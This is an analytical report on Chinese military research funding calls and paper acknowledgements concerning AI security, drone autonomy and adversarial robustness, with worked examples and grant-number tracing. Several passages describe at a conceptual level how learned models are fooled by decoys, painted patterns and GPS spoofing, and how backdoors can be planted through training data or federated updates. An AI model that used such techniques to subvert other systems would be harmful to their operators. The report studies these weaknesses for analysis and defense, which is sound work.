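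One bidder gets at most 4 million yuan (about $600,000 at the time) over 36 months, or about 1.3 million yuan a year, enough for a university group or a small company team. This is the median cap for the 66 items on the list, which range from 1.5 million to 20 million yuan. The sum is plausible because nobody has to manufacture a chip. The tests run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new design. The most expensive item on the list, at 20 million yuan, requires samples of a new processor. The readiness level also fits the sum, since level 4 means that the parts work together in a laboratory.

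An inspector can easily check these targets by counting the applications and testing whether attacks using the seven kinds of flaw fail. But the team could choose flaws that its design handles well, and the item neither limits how much the protection may slow the computer nor requires an independent group to attack the prototype. A design could pass and still be defeated by an attacker who combined two flaws in a way nobody had tested.

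The item is also about ordinary computer security and doesn't mention machine learning. A drone with such a computer would be harder to hijack through its software, and its image recogniser would be harder to replace or tamper with, but a pattern painted on a truck's roof would fool the recogniser as easily as before.

### Fast decisions for drones

Item 61403110304, from the field-fund call of August 2018, is much smaller and less precise. It is for research on how a drone can make quick decisions by itself when fighting an opponent. Each project can receive up to 500,000 yuan (about $73,000 at the time), and the call lists three expected awards, so the topic could cost at most 1.5 million yuan.

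This item can be attributed to the Department more firmly than the 2022 list, although it doesn't name an issuer either. It is labelled 一般领域基金 (general field-fund project), a category in the bureau's rules from the previous year, and its date falls within the plan those rules covered. If the bureau followed those rules, seven experts read anonymized bids without meeting the applicants, and the three best went through, provided each had at least 55 points.

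The researchers are to judge the situation, work out what the opponent intends and choose an action. The suggested subjects include game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. The list is explicitly incomplete, so a team could bring its own approach.

The only number in the targets is the three kinds of confrontation that the team must model. The team must also predict how an opponent's speed, direction and general situation will change, and both the analysis and the predictions have to run in "real time". The item doesn't define real time, though how fast the program runs could decide the fight. If two drones fly towards each other at 50 metres a second each, they get 100 metres closer while a program takes a second to decide, but only 10 metres closer if it takes a tenth of a second.

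The wording also sets no measure of whether the decisions are good. A team could satisfy it with a program that quickly chose bad moves in three simulated settings. The team would not have to show what happens when the opponent feints, which is the obvious way to deceive a machine that infers intentions from speed and direction. At this price, the Department was probably paying three teams for early ideas to see which was worth more money. For a poorly understood problem, that may well be more useful than funding one expensive attempt with exact targets.

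### What fixed targets do to research

Numerical targets are useful to a body that buys research from contractors it does not know well. The official who accepts the work may not be an expert in it, and a list of thresholds lets him decide without relying on the contractor's own assessment. Targets also protect the contractor, because a dissatisfied client cannot easily refuse a prototype that meets every figure in the contract. In a system with a history of overly close ties between officials and suppliers, rules that leave little to personal judgement may also make favouritism harder.

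The drawback is that a team has to know roughly what it will find before it starts. If researchers on the architecture project discovered a new class of attack that no processor could stop, the finding might be worth more than the prototype, but it would not count towards any of the targets, so a sensible team would finish the seven demonstrations first. This is a bigger problem for security research than for most engineering. A battery that meets its specification on the test bench will usually do about as well in the field, but an attacker can read a security system's specification and look for whatever it left out.

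The usefulness of a numerical target depends on what it measures. Another item on the 2022 list requires the team to find at least ten undisclosed flaws in processor chips. These are as easy to count as seven kinds of known flaw, but a team can't meet the target by practising on familiar cases. A third item, on an experimental type of chip, requires accuracy no worse than the international level at the time, so the standard rises if researchers elsewhere make progress. Similar targets would suit work on adversarial robustness. For example, a call could require a classifier to withstand the latest attacks from an independent team rather than a fixed set of altered pictures.

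The Department's scoring makes some allowance for open-ended work. In the blind review of field-fund bids, originality and basic theory together are worth up to 50 of the 90 points, and there are none for technical targets or a schedule. For shared technologies, targets and schedule are worth 15 points. The bureau evidently expects exact figures to matter more as a technology matures. But even field-fund applicants have to answer a question set by someone else, and an expert can give a bid zero if they think it falls outside the topic's technical field. The first stage of Rapid Support, which pays at most half a million yuan, seems to leave more room than the Department's other schemes for researchers who want to know why something fails before promising to fix it.

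## What do the published calls ask for on AI security and reliable autonomy?

Three documents describe research topics in enough detail to answer this question, and only one of their 325 topics is directly about making a learned model withstand interference. That topic is in the 2025 guide of the 群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室, the national key laboratory for swarms and autonomy, whose sponsor is unknown. The other two documents, the field-fund call of August 2018 and the 2022 list of open projects (*2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*), probably come from the Equipment Development Department. Their 316 topics include no clear example, though a fair number concern missing information, reliability and ordinary cybersecurity.

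### A rule for sorting the topics

These counts depend on where one draws the lines. The rule here has three classes:

- Direct: the team must make a learned model (a program that gets its behaviour from data) withstand deliberate interference, or protect the model itself from theft or tampering.
- Adjacent: the team must make software, an unmanned system or a human-machine system reliable, or verify that it is. Topics also count if an unmanned or learning system has to keep working with missing or false information, lost machines or disrupted communications, or if they deal with ordinary cybersecurity.
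- Neither: everything else.

Darkness, bad weather and noise do not count as disruptions, because nearly every sensor project has to cope with them. Mechanical wear and the jamming of ordinary radars and missiles do not count either. A project to build a program that predicts engine failures counts as neither AI security nor reliable autonomy, because it aims to make the engine more reliable, not the program. The word "robust" counts only if robustness appears in the targets or is the problem the team has to solve.

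| Document | Topics | Direct | Adjacent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 field-fund call | 250 | 0 | 15 | 235 |
| 2022 list | 66 | 0 | 7 | 59 |
| 2025 laboratory guide | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Another reader could reasonably move half a dozen topics between "adjacent" and "neither". The "direct" column depends less on the reader's judgment, though one topic from 2018 is borderline.

A keyword search would have given a worse answer, because four of the five titles in the 2018 call that contain 安全 (safety or security) are about preventing explosives, such as fuzes, detonators and rocket propellant, from going off too early. The fifth is about software flaws in connected devices.

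### The 2018 call: missing information and lost drones

The fifteen adjacent topics from 2018 are listed below. Each award is capped at 500,000 yuan, except under the formation-control topic (61403110307), where the cap is 3 million. If the Department made every planned award at the full amount, the fifteen topics would cost between 25.5 and 29.5 million yuan.

| Number | What the team must achieve | Awards |
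|---|---|---|
| 61400010205 | Assess how credible a simulation is when it combines reusable parts | 4 |
| 61400020107 | Measure and model the reliability of drone swarms, covering over 90% of the relevant parameters | 2–4 |
| 61400020402 | Model how human error, machine faults and outside shocks set each other off, within 10% of simulated results | 2–4 |
| 61400020403 | Predict failures in running software with at least 80% accuracy | 2–4 |
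| 61400020404 | Locate interacting faults in a program of at least 20,000 lines | 2–4 |
| 61403110303 | Give a drone awareness of its surroundings from incomplete information | 3 |
| 61403110306 | Position drones relative to each other with limited communications | 3 |
| 61403110307 | Control tight formations of at least 15 drones robustly | 2 |
| 61403110308 | Network more than 64 drones, and regroup within a minute | 3 |
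| 61403120205 | Plan operations by reinforcement learning from incomplete information | 3 |
| 61403120304 | Reconstruct an enemy's command network from false or missing data | 3 |
| 61403120404 | Compute a new network layout within half a second when a drone or link is lost | 3 |
| 61403120502 | Detect 15 types of flaw in connected devices | 3 |
| 61404130110 | Build a radar for unmanned combat aircraft that suppresses jamming by at least 20 decibels | 3 |
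| 61405180103 | Verify aircraft landing guidance to a level of 10⁻⁷ from few measurements | 3 |

The topic closest to adversarial robustness is 61403120304. It concerns inverse modelling, which here means working back from observed data to the enemy command network that produced them and the way that network changes its orders. The method has to be robust when some data are false or missing.

A program might log radio traffic among ten posts and take the busiest one for the headquarters. Random errors in the log affect all ten posts about equally, so the real headquarters still stands out. But an opponent who guesses the method can park a truck in a field and have it transmit all day, and the program will pick the truck. The only accuracy target, above 90 percent, applies when the signal has ten times the power of the noise, so it covers random errors but not decoys like the truck. The description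 also leaves open whether the false data come from an opponent or from faulty equipment, and whether the program has to learn from examples. The topic would count as direct on a generous reading, in which an opponent supplies the false data and the program has to learn.

Call 61403110303 focuses on how drones handle incomplete information when they are breaking through defenses or run into an enemy unexpectedly. The team's program must recognise at least 90 percent of known signals and detect at least 80 percent of typical signals with only some known features. The call sets no limit on false alarms, so a program could reach the detection rate by reporting threats that are not there. An opponent might find that useful, because a drone that flees from nonexistent radars is out of action without having been shot down.

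The team working on topic 61403120205 uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulation and adjusts itself according to how well they turn out. The network has to plan joint operations and infer the state of the battlefield from incomplete information with more than 80 percent accuracy. It also has to justify its plans, including the choice of forces, ammunition, targets, aim points and timing. The budget is half a million yuan, which is small for this much work. Of the 2018 topics, this one is closest to what civilian researchers call explainable AI. A commander could use the justification to catch a foolish plan, but it would help less if the network had misread the situation, since a plan can follow sensibly from a false picture.

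The swarm-reliability topic, 61400020107, deals with a problem that single machines do not have. A swarm can lose members and still do its job, and its job may change in flight. Suppose a mission starts with 20 drones and needs 16, and each drone works with probability 0.9 independently of the others. The chance of success is

$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{20-k}\approx 0.96$$

If the mission needed all 20, the chance would be only 0.12. Spare drones therefore help a lot, but only if the drones fail independently. If every drone carries the same image recogniser and one painted pattern fools it, all 20 fail at once and the four spares don't help. The targets require the team to model the swarm's structure, its changing states and the links between its parts. The targets don't list weaknesses that all the drones share, though a thorough team could include them.

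Item 61400020402 adds human error and deals with failures in which the order of events matters. For example, a tired operator may misread a warning he would have understood an hour earlier, and his mistake may then overload a machine that was already wearing out. The team has to find a formula for such chains of events that stays within 10 percent of a simulation's results. However, the formula could match the simulation perfectly while both leave out whatever causes real accidents.

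Two of the drone topics include security or robustness but set no measurable targets for them. The suggested research for the swarm network (61403110308) includes jamming resistance and data security, but the topic's four targets cover only the number of drones, the bandwidth, the time to regroup and the time for a new drone to join. The formation-control methods in 61403110307 must "meet robustness requirements", which the topic does not specify.

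### How accurate is accurate enough?

Topic 61405180103, on landing guidance, has by far the strictest figure among the adjacent topics: 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, which is presumably the chance that the system misleads a pilot without warning. Testers cannot feasibly confirm so small a risk by flying approaches, because they would need about 30 million without a failure to be 95 percent confident that it is below that figure. The team therefore has to find a method that works with few measurements.

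The targets for learned models are very different. Topic 61405180104 covers deep-learning navigation, with test flights by a small, fast drone that must avoid more than 95 percent of obstacles. That target is a success rate at an ordinary task, so the topic counts as neither AI security nor reliable autonomy. At exactly 95 percent, a drone that meets ten obstacles avoids all of them only about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$).

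Another topic in the "neither" class, 61403120405, is for recognising behaviour such as firing a gun or throwing a grenade. The program must handle soldiers, civilians, rioters and vehicles, and its output is for autonomous unmanned platforms and fire-control systems. It must distinguish at least five kinds of behaviour within one second, with at least 80 percent accuracy. The title places the work in a "complex adversarial environment" (复杂对抗环境), but the requirements do not cover people who disguise a weapon or deliberately act suspiciously. They also set no separate limit for the worst error, mistaking a civilian for an attacker.

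The field fund pays for early research, and 80 percent may have been ambitious in 2018 for video from a moving platform, so these figures don't show that the Department would accept a weapon that is wrong one time in five. The comparison with landing guidance still matters, because aviation engineers had decades of practice in stating and checking tiny failure rates, while the AI topics used average accuracy, which is a poor measure of rare or deliberately provoked errors. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network, so a call in 2018 could have covered the subject.

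### The 2022 list: protecting the computer around the model

Six of the 66 topics on the 2022 list concern the security of hardware, software or data. Their funding caps total 29.4 million yuan, just under a tenth of the 303.2 million for the whole list. One is the computing architecture with built-in security. Two are for finding flaws, one in processors and the other in operating systems, databases and office software. The remaining three are for protecting programs from tampering, data from the people who process it, and encryption keys inside reconfigurable chips.

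None of the six requires a learned model to withstand manipulated inputs, but three have some bearing on AI security.

The largest, at 6.5 million yuan over two years, is for checking that nobody has changed a computer's software (31511120402). The description lists as a problem that some Chinese operating systems depend on Microsoft technology to start up securely. The winner has to build a chain of digital signatures that begins in the hardware and covers programs, important configuration files and "important resource files". The last category could include the numbers that make up a trained neural network. If an intruder replaced them, the signature would no longer match and the computer could refuse to load the network. This would not stop a backdoor planted through the training data, because the developers would sign the corrupted network themselves and it would pass every later check.

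Topic 31511130302, capped at 2.8 million yuan, comes closest to learned models. It funds work on secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. For example, three bases could work out how many drones they have lost in total without revealing their own numbers. Each base splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one part and gives one to each of the others. Each base then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three announced sums add up to the total.

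The winner must use methods of this kind for statistics and for training models jointly. For one common type of model, two parties with 50,000 rows and 500 columns of data each must finish the training in under 1,000 seconds. The topic is only adjacent to AI security because these methods protect the data but leave the finished model as easy to fool as any other. They may even make one attack easier, because parties that cannot see each other's data will have trouble noticing that one of them has contributed false examples.

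The third, 31513010203, is for protecting encryption on reconfigurable chips. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it is processing, so someone who measures it thousands of times can work out the secret key. The winner will receive up to 6 million yuan to carry out such attacks with machine learning and design a chip module that better resists them. The project isn't meant to protect machine learning itself, but it could help keep a model secret if the chip stored the model in encrypted form.

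The seventh adjacent topic is operating despite jamming. Item 31511060202, capped at 5 million yuan, is for a system that analyzes a drone's video and sends a short description when there is too little bandwidth for pictures. The system may use at most 32 kilobytes a second and must detect targets with at least 85 percent accuracy. Its descriptions must score at least 30 percent on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference.

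BLEU-4 is a poor measure for this purpose. Take the reference "two tanks are hidden behind the school" and suppose the system sends "two trucks are hidden behind the school". Six of the seven single words match, along with four of the six pairs, three of the five triples and two of the four sequences of four. The score is the fourth root of the product:

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.64$$

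That score is more than double the requirement, even though the message gets the most important word wrong. The separate detection target reduces this problem, but neither target covers a tank that its crew has painted to look like a truck.

Even a topic on hardware for recognising targets sets no figure for correct recognition. Topic 31513010107 provides up to 7 million yuan to develop an analog computing chip that saves power during surveillance and runs faster during a strike, when it uses less precise numbers. The demonstration must process 30 images a second, but the topic does not limit how many targets the chip may miss or confuse because of the lower precision.

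### The 2025 laboratory guide: learning to work through jamming

The laboratory's guide offers up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for each of seven topics and up to 250,000 yuan for each of the other two, so all nine would cost at most 1.9 million yuan. The references to electronic warfare make a military purpose obvious, but without a named sponsor the topics cannot be attributed to either CMC body.

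Topic 6 is the only one in the three documents that directly addresses AI security and reliable autonomy. It covers groups of robots that use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several machines learn to act together. In electronic warfare, the bandwidth of their radio links changes and the links suffer several kinds of interference. The research team must analyse how interference with information affects how well the robots' learned behaviour performs, and develop algorithms that adapt.

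The difficulty is that each robot decides partly on the basis of messages from the others. Suppose three robots have learned in simulation to surround a building, and each always knew where the other two were. If a jammer cuts off one robot, its learned program receives an empty or outdated message, a situation that it never met in training. It may stop, or drive to a corner that another robot has already taken. The obvious remedy is to jam the messages during training as well. If $\pi$ is the robots' learned behaviour, $c$ a pattern of interference and $R$ the score for the mission, the training would then aim for

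$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[R(\pi,c)\big]$$

This gives the best average result over random interference. A clever opponent does not jam at random, however, but waits for the moment when a lost message does the most harm. Preparing for him means training against the worst case, as in adversarial training, with $C$ as the set of everything he is able to do:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{c\in C} R(\pi,c)$$

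The guide leaves the choice to the team. It requires a simulation, source code, at least three reports and one paper, but sets no numerical target for performance under jamming. A team could therefore meet the requirements with the average-case version. It could also address only lost and delayed messages, and not forged ones, which are more dangerous.

Topic 2, on sharing information among different kinds of unmanned ground vehicles, covers forged data. The team is to use a blockchain, a shared log in which every entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so the other vehicles notice if anyone alters an old entry. But a blockchain also preserves mistakes. If a decoy fools one vehicle's camera, the false sighting enters the log with a valid signature. The topic also includes comparing several vehicles to find one that behaves abnormally, which might catch such an error if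 the others have a better view.

Topics 4 and 7 are about navigation. In topic 4, unmanned vehicles lose satellite navigation on snow-covered roads and have to rely on motion sensors, laser scanners and a map of the road network. Topic 7 includes a way to measure how reliable each sensor is. This matters because vehicles usually combine sensors according to their assumed precision. If a satellite receiver is normally accurate to one metre and a laser scanner to three, the standard method gives the receiver nine times the weight. When someone sends false satellite signals that put the vehicle 30 metres to the east, the combined estimate moves 27 metres east. A vehicle that detected the disagreement and gave the receiver less weight would have a much smaller error. Topic 1, the last of the four adjacent topics, is about sharing radio frequencies while both sides jam.

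### Why a topic can be missing from an open list

The absence of robustness topics from the 2018 call and the 2022 list is only weak evidence that the Department does not fund them. The 66 topics on the 2022 list are not a random sample of everything on offer, because officials chose topics they were willing to publish. If the sample had been random, finding no robustness topics would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that they made up less than about 5 percent of the total.

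The 2022 list lacks the lead project that seven of its winners have to help, and the numbering suggests that other topics may be missing too. The two topics on finding flaws have numbers ending in 0305 and 0306, but 0301 to 0304 in the same group are missing. The 2018 call has similar gaps. The group with most of its AI topics, whose numbers start with 6140312, has sixteen topics but is missing twelve lower numbers. Restricted topics could explain these gaps, as could an earlier round that used the lower numbers. The earlier round may be the more likely explanation for 2018, because the missing numbers nearly always come first.

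The Science and Technology Commission reveals even less. For example, a staff profile at the China University of Mining and Technology lists a basic-research project led by Wang Jun of the School of Information and Control Engineering, which the Commission funded from June 2020 to June 2022. The profile gives the title as 智能******技术, "intelligent ****** technology". The hidden words could refer to robustness, target recognition, drone control or something else.

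Secrecy could make the published calls overstate or understate the military's interest in AI security. Officials have good reason to keep calls for defenses off a public list, but scientists worldwide publish methods for attacking and defending neural networks, so an ordinary academic project on the subject would reveal little. The absence of such calls is therefore slightly better evidence about basic research, where openness carries less risk, than about work on actual equipment.

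Robustness research can also take place under a title that doesn't mention it. For example, a team with a grant for recognising targets in a "complex battlefield environment" may decide that this environment includes camouflage patterns designed to fool neural networks. Officials also divide calls by subject. The 2022 list covers only shared information systems, so a topic on the robustness of a missile's image recogniser might belong on another list even if it were open.

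### Has the emphasis changed since 2022?

None of the three documents mentions adversarial examples (对抗样本), trustworthy AI or the security of large models. Large models do appear in the laboratory's topic 3 for 2025, under which the team is to train a large vision model to recognise drivable ground by day and night, then shrink it to run on a vehicle. The topic covers accuracy in unfamiliar terrain but not attacks on the model.

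More than half of the laboratory's topics are direct or adjacent, compared with 6 percent in 2018 and 11 percent in 2022. The difference reflects the scope of each call rather than a trend. The 2018 call covers the whole range of weapons technology, from ship propellers to welding, and the 2022 list consists largely of chips and electronic components. A laboratory for autonomous swarms naturally has a higher share of topics on jamming and lost signals, and probably would have in 2018 too.

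Finding a real change would require comparing two rounds of the same scheme, such as the field fund's topics on drones and intelligent systems in 2018 and in a recent year. The targets would matter more than the titles. If a newer topic still had a target of 80 percent accuracy on ordinary images, that would indicate little change, even with "trustworthy" in its name. A target for minimum accuracy under attack would be new.

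## What do acknowledgements in research papers reveal?

Scientists usually thank their funders in a short note at the start or end of a paper that lists each program and grant number. The note can connect a study to a military program even if the call for proposals was secret. It is also evidence that somebody got the money and produced research, while a call only proves that a funder was looking for bidders. But program names vary in translation, and military and civilian grant numbers can look almost the same.

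### Following a grant number

*A survey on adversarial training for robust learning* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits a CMC program in a first-page footnote, but the Chinese and English versions of the footnote name different programs. The Chinese version names the technical-field fund of the Basic Strengthening Program (国防科技基础加强技术领域基金), which belongs to the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. The English version calls the same grant "National Defense Basic Scientific Research Funds". This is a nearly literal translation of 国防基础科研, the name of SASTIND's program, so someone who read only the English would credit the wrong organisation.

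The grant number, 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287, is the same in both versions. It starts with the year and ends with what looks like a serial number. JCJQ are the initials of *jīchǔ jiāqiáng*, "basic strengthening", and JJ those of *jījīn*, "fund". The Chinese footnote supports this reading because it puts the number right next to the program's name. The initials alone would be weak evidence, since many Chinese phrases share them.

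The same code appears in a medical paper, *Shared and Unshared Feature Extraction in Major Depression During Music Listening*, which acknowledges two grants from a "National Foundation in China", 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252 and JCKY2019110B009. The first is from the Basic Strengthening Program. The second is probably from SASTIND, because JCKY fits *jīchǔ kēyán* ("basic scientific research"), the last part of its program's name. If so, the paper uses one vague English name for two organisations.

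Searching for English names will therefore miss many grants. Translators can render 基础 as "basic", "fundamental" or "foundation", and 加强 as "strengthening", "enhancement" or "reinforcement", and a search for all nine combinations would still have missed both of these papers. Searching for "JCJQ" would have found them, as long as the search allowed for small differences in format, such as the 2020 number ending in three digits and the 2022 number in four.

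| Pattern | Example | Source of the money | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-JCJQ-JJ-digits | 2022-JCJQ-JJ-0287 | Basic Strengthening Program, technical-field fund | Name and number together in a Chinese footnote |
| 614 and eight more digits | 61403110304 | Probably the Equipment Development Department's field fund | Topic numbers in the 2018 call |
| JCKY and year | JCKY2019110B009 | Probably SASTIND | Initials only |
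| Year and YF | 2017YFA0700904 | National Key R&D Program (civilian) | Name and number together in a paper |
| Usually eight digits, often 61 or 62 first | 61601397 | National Natural Science Foundation (civilian) | Name and number together in a paper |

The match for the field fund is less certain than the one for JCJQ, because the 2018 call does not show how winners cite their grants. The call gives each topic a number, such as 61403110304 for fast decisions by drones. The Department planned three awards for that topic, so the teams would need extra digits or separate contract numbers to tell their grants apart. An acknowledgement with both a 614 number and the fund's Chinese name would confirm the match.

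A 614 number can mislead when it appears without the name, because the Natural Science Foundation uses similar numbers. The Foundation's numbers for the information sciences start with 61 or 62, and the third digit gives the year, so 61601397 dates from 2016 and a grant from 2014 can begin with 614. Length is not a reliable test either. Most of the Foundation's numbers have eight digits, but *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, credits the Foundation for grant 61620106010, which has eleven.

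The "173" in the Basic Strengthening Program's other name also leads people to confuse it with the 973 Program, through which the Ministry of Science and Technology used to fund civilian basic research. The 973 Program's official English name was the National Basic Research Program, so a translation such as "National Basic Research Strengthening Program" looks like a variant of it. Grant numbers can distinguish the two programs, because 973 grant numbers have the letters CB after the year.

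An analyst should start with the Chinese footnote, check that the grant's name and number match, and leave the grant unidentified if only a vague English name is available.

### A survey of defenses for image classifiers

The survey has seven authors, five of whom work at Yantai University, a civilian institution in Shandong province. Another works at both Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Wuhan Digital Engineering Institute, which belongs to the state shipbuilding group. The corresponding author, Wang Haipeng, is at the PLA's Naval Aviation University, in an institute for information fusion (combining data from several sensors). The team also had two grants from the Natural Science Foundation and one from a Shandong provincial fund.

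Sui and colleagues survey research on the adversarial robustness of image classifiers and report no experiments of their own. They sort the defenses into three families. The first cleans the picture before the classifier processes it, for example by removing noise. These methods work poorly against changes too small for a person to see, and they can also spoil normal pictures. The second changes the network itself by adding parts or altering how it trains. Sui and colleagues concentrate on the third, adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered pictures.

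Adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse at ordinary pictures. In its standard form, the training counts only the errors on altered pictures, so nothing rewards the classifier for doing better on the originals. Sui and colleagues compare eight ways of measuring the error. One of them, from a 2019 method called TRADES, combines accuracy on the original with consistency between the two versions:

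$$-\log f_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, and $f_y(x)$ the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the altered picture differ from those for the original. $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts.

Suppose two classifiers judge whether a picture contains a truck, and it does. Classifier A gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on an altered version. Classifier B gives 0.6 on both. Standard adversarial training ranks them equally, because each has an error of $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$ on the altered version. With $\lambda=1$, TRADES gives A an error of $0.11+0.31=0.42$ and B an error of $0.51+0=0.51$, so A, which is much better on the original, ranks higher. With $\lambda=2$, A's error rises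 to 0.73 while B's stays at 0.51, so B ranks higher. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines how much accuracy on unaltered pictures to give up for steadier answers under attack.

The second drawback is the extra computation. The trainers have to attack their own classifier with every batch of pictures, and the stronger attacks take several steps. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The survey covers several shortcuts, including one that starts each round of training with the alterations from the previous one.

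Sui and colleagues give less space to attacks on physical objects, though these are closer to field conditions. They note that snow, rain and changes in brightness can cause a classifier to make errors even without an attacker, and that an attacker can cause them deliberately with a visible patch. They also describe patterns that make an object easier to recognise. The owner of a landing pad could paint one on it to help a drone find it in bad weather.

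The survey reports that in 2023 adversarial training still gave unsatisfactory protection against several kinds of strong attack. The survey lists combined attacks and low efficiency as problems for future research.

The grant behind the survey may have a narrower or broader subject than the survey itself. The footnote does not include the project's title or identify which author held the grant. The project could be about robustness as a whole, or about something like recognising ships, with manipulated images as one of the difficulties. A literature review is a common first product of a new project. The grant dates from 2022, and the journal received the manuscript on 27 October that year, so the authors either worked quickly after the award or had started before it.

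### Military employers and civilian funders

Scientists who work for the armed forces can study AI security without an outside grant, because the military already pays their salaries. Affiliations are therefore also evidence of military funding, and sometimes stronger evidence than acknowledgements. For example, Liu, Guo and colleagues all list a laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology as their affiliation in *Survey of Backdoor Attack and Defense Algorithms Based on Federated Learning*. The university answers directly to the CMC.

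Federated learning lets many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The server cannot see how a participant arrived at its changes, so a dishonest participant can send changes that plant a backdoor. At least one group inside the military's university system is working on this weakness, which the 2022 open topic on joint training did not cover.

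In *Robust Adversarial Defense Boundary-Based Speech Forgery Method Recognition* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at the PLA's Army Engineering University in Nanjing study how to recognise the method used to forge a voice recording when an attacker is trying to mislead the recogniser.

The military connection is looser in *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the risks of the kind of AI behind chatbots. One of its nine authors works at the Institute of Computer Application of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. The first author has posts at Zhejiang University and at a college of Guizhou University called 人民武装学院, roughly "People's Armed Forces College". On the English title page it is the "College of Renwu", from the first syllables of the Chinese words for "people"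 and "armed", so English readers can't tell from the name what kind of college it is.

Other Chinese research on the same subjects lists only civilian or corporate sponsors. The Tsinghua paper, on training a classifier against a whole range of altered pictures instead of the single worst one, lists the Natural Science Foundation, the National Key R&D Program, a joint program with Huawei and the American chipmaker Nvidia, among others. One author also had fellowships from Baidu and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. *M3-SafetyBench*, by Yang, Cheng and colleagues, presents a test of the safety of Chinese language models in general use and in education. Its listed funders are the Natural Science Foundation, a Beijing city fund, a program for young scientists, and a research fund that the technology company Ant Group runs with China's AI association.

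Of these papers, only the survey by Sui and colleagues, which is about image classifiers, both addresses AI security and acknowledges an identified CMC grant. The papers were not chosen at random, so they cannot be used to estimate how many such grants exist. The survey shows that the Basic Strengthening Program has supported at least one team working on adversarial robustness, a subject that none of the Equipment Development Department's open topics from 2018 or 2022 clearly covered. A civilian university and a naval one worked together under this grant.

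The papers do not show whether CMC programs have moved from image classifiers to large models. By 2025, researchers at military and weapons institutions were publishing on several kinds of AI security, including the risks of language models, but their affiliations do not identify which program funded their work. A recent change in funding might also not show up in papers yet. Grants from the technical-field fund can last three years, so a team that won one in late 2024 could still be working on it in 2027, and its last papers might appear a year later.

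### Two American attempts at counting

American investigators have used the same two kinds of evidence on a much larger scale to find out how often American public money supports research with Chinese defense institutions. They looked for American grants and Chinese employers, so their totals do not measure what the CMC funds.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, covers papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged funding or other research support from the US Department of Defense and had a collaborator at a Chinese institution. Committee staff found about 1,400 such papers and more than 300 grants. After checking the Chinese institutions, they classed just over 700 of the papers, about half, as collaborations with China's defense research and industrial base.

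That category includes designated defense laboratories, the nuclear weapons academy, the "Seven Sons of National Defense" universities, which have long-standing ties to the arms industry, and other universities that SASTIND helps to run. Because it includes whole universities, a mathematician at one of them is classified the same way as a missile engineer unless someone checks affiliations below the university level. The classification is reasonable for deciding which partnerships deserve a closer look, but using it to count joint weapons research would give far too high a number.

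In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) use a narrower definition, counting only national-level laboratories that China itself designates as defense laboratories. The three work with the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit. They searched the publication database Dimensions for articles from January 2019 to July 2025 that these laboratories had co-written with American institutions, and found nearly 1,800, involving 45 laboratories.

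In earlier congressional testimony, Stoff used a broad definition, closer to the Committee's. Over nearly the same period, he counted about 27,000 articles that American institutions had written with Chinese institutions that were part of the military or supported defense research, about 15 times the narrow count. Any count of "defense-linked" papers should therefore come with its definition, because the definition affects the result more than any other choice.

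Stoff and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in even the narrow definition. They do not know what criteria China uses to designate a defense laboratory, and many laboratories without the label also do classified or military work. The naming problem that affects grants also arises here, because most of the 45 laboratories omit "defense" or "national defense" from their official English names. The team therefore had to list the Chinese and English variants for each one. An American university that checked only a prospective partner's English name could easily miss the defense connection.

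Of the nearly 1,800 articles, 313 (about 17 percent) acknowledged US federal funding. Stoff and colleagues traced those grants, which totaled at least $943.5 million, nearly 72 percent of it from the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine. They consider the total too low because they could not find the amounts for some grants and facility contracts. But it averages about $3 million per article, far more than a typical paper costs, so it probably includes a lot of money that paid for other work under the same grants. Acknowledgements don't show how much of a grant went into a paper.

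Neither count is a good measure of research on AI security. Stoff and colleagues found articles in many fields besides AI, and about a third of their articles involve just three laboratories for aerospace materials. Both counts exclude the survey by Sui and colleagues, because all its authors work in China and all its funders are Chinese.

Someone with access to a large publication database could also start from the funding notes, searching them for JCJQ, keeping the papers on adversarial examples, backdoors and related subjects, and checking the Chinese footnotes by hand. The grant number would usually be correct even where the English name was wrong. To learn whether AI security's share is rising, they would also have to count all the other JCJQ papers for each year, because a growing program produces more papers on every subject.

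### How much a grant number proves

The paper on depression lists seven grant and scholarship numbers without stating what each award paid for. The JCJQ grant may have covered a student's salary or a computer. It may also have paid for the mathematics, since a method that separates overlapping signals in brain recordings can have other uses. Or the authors may have named every grant their laboratory held, which is tempting for scientists who have to show their funders a list of publications. The acknowledgement is therefore not enough to conclude that the Chinese military was interested in how depressed people listen to music.

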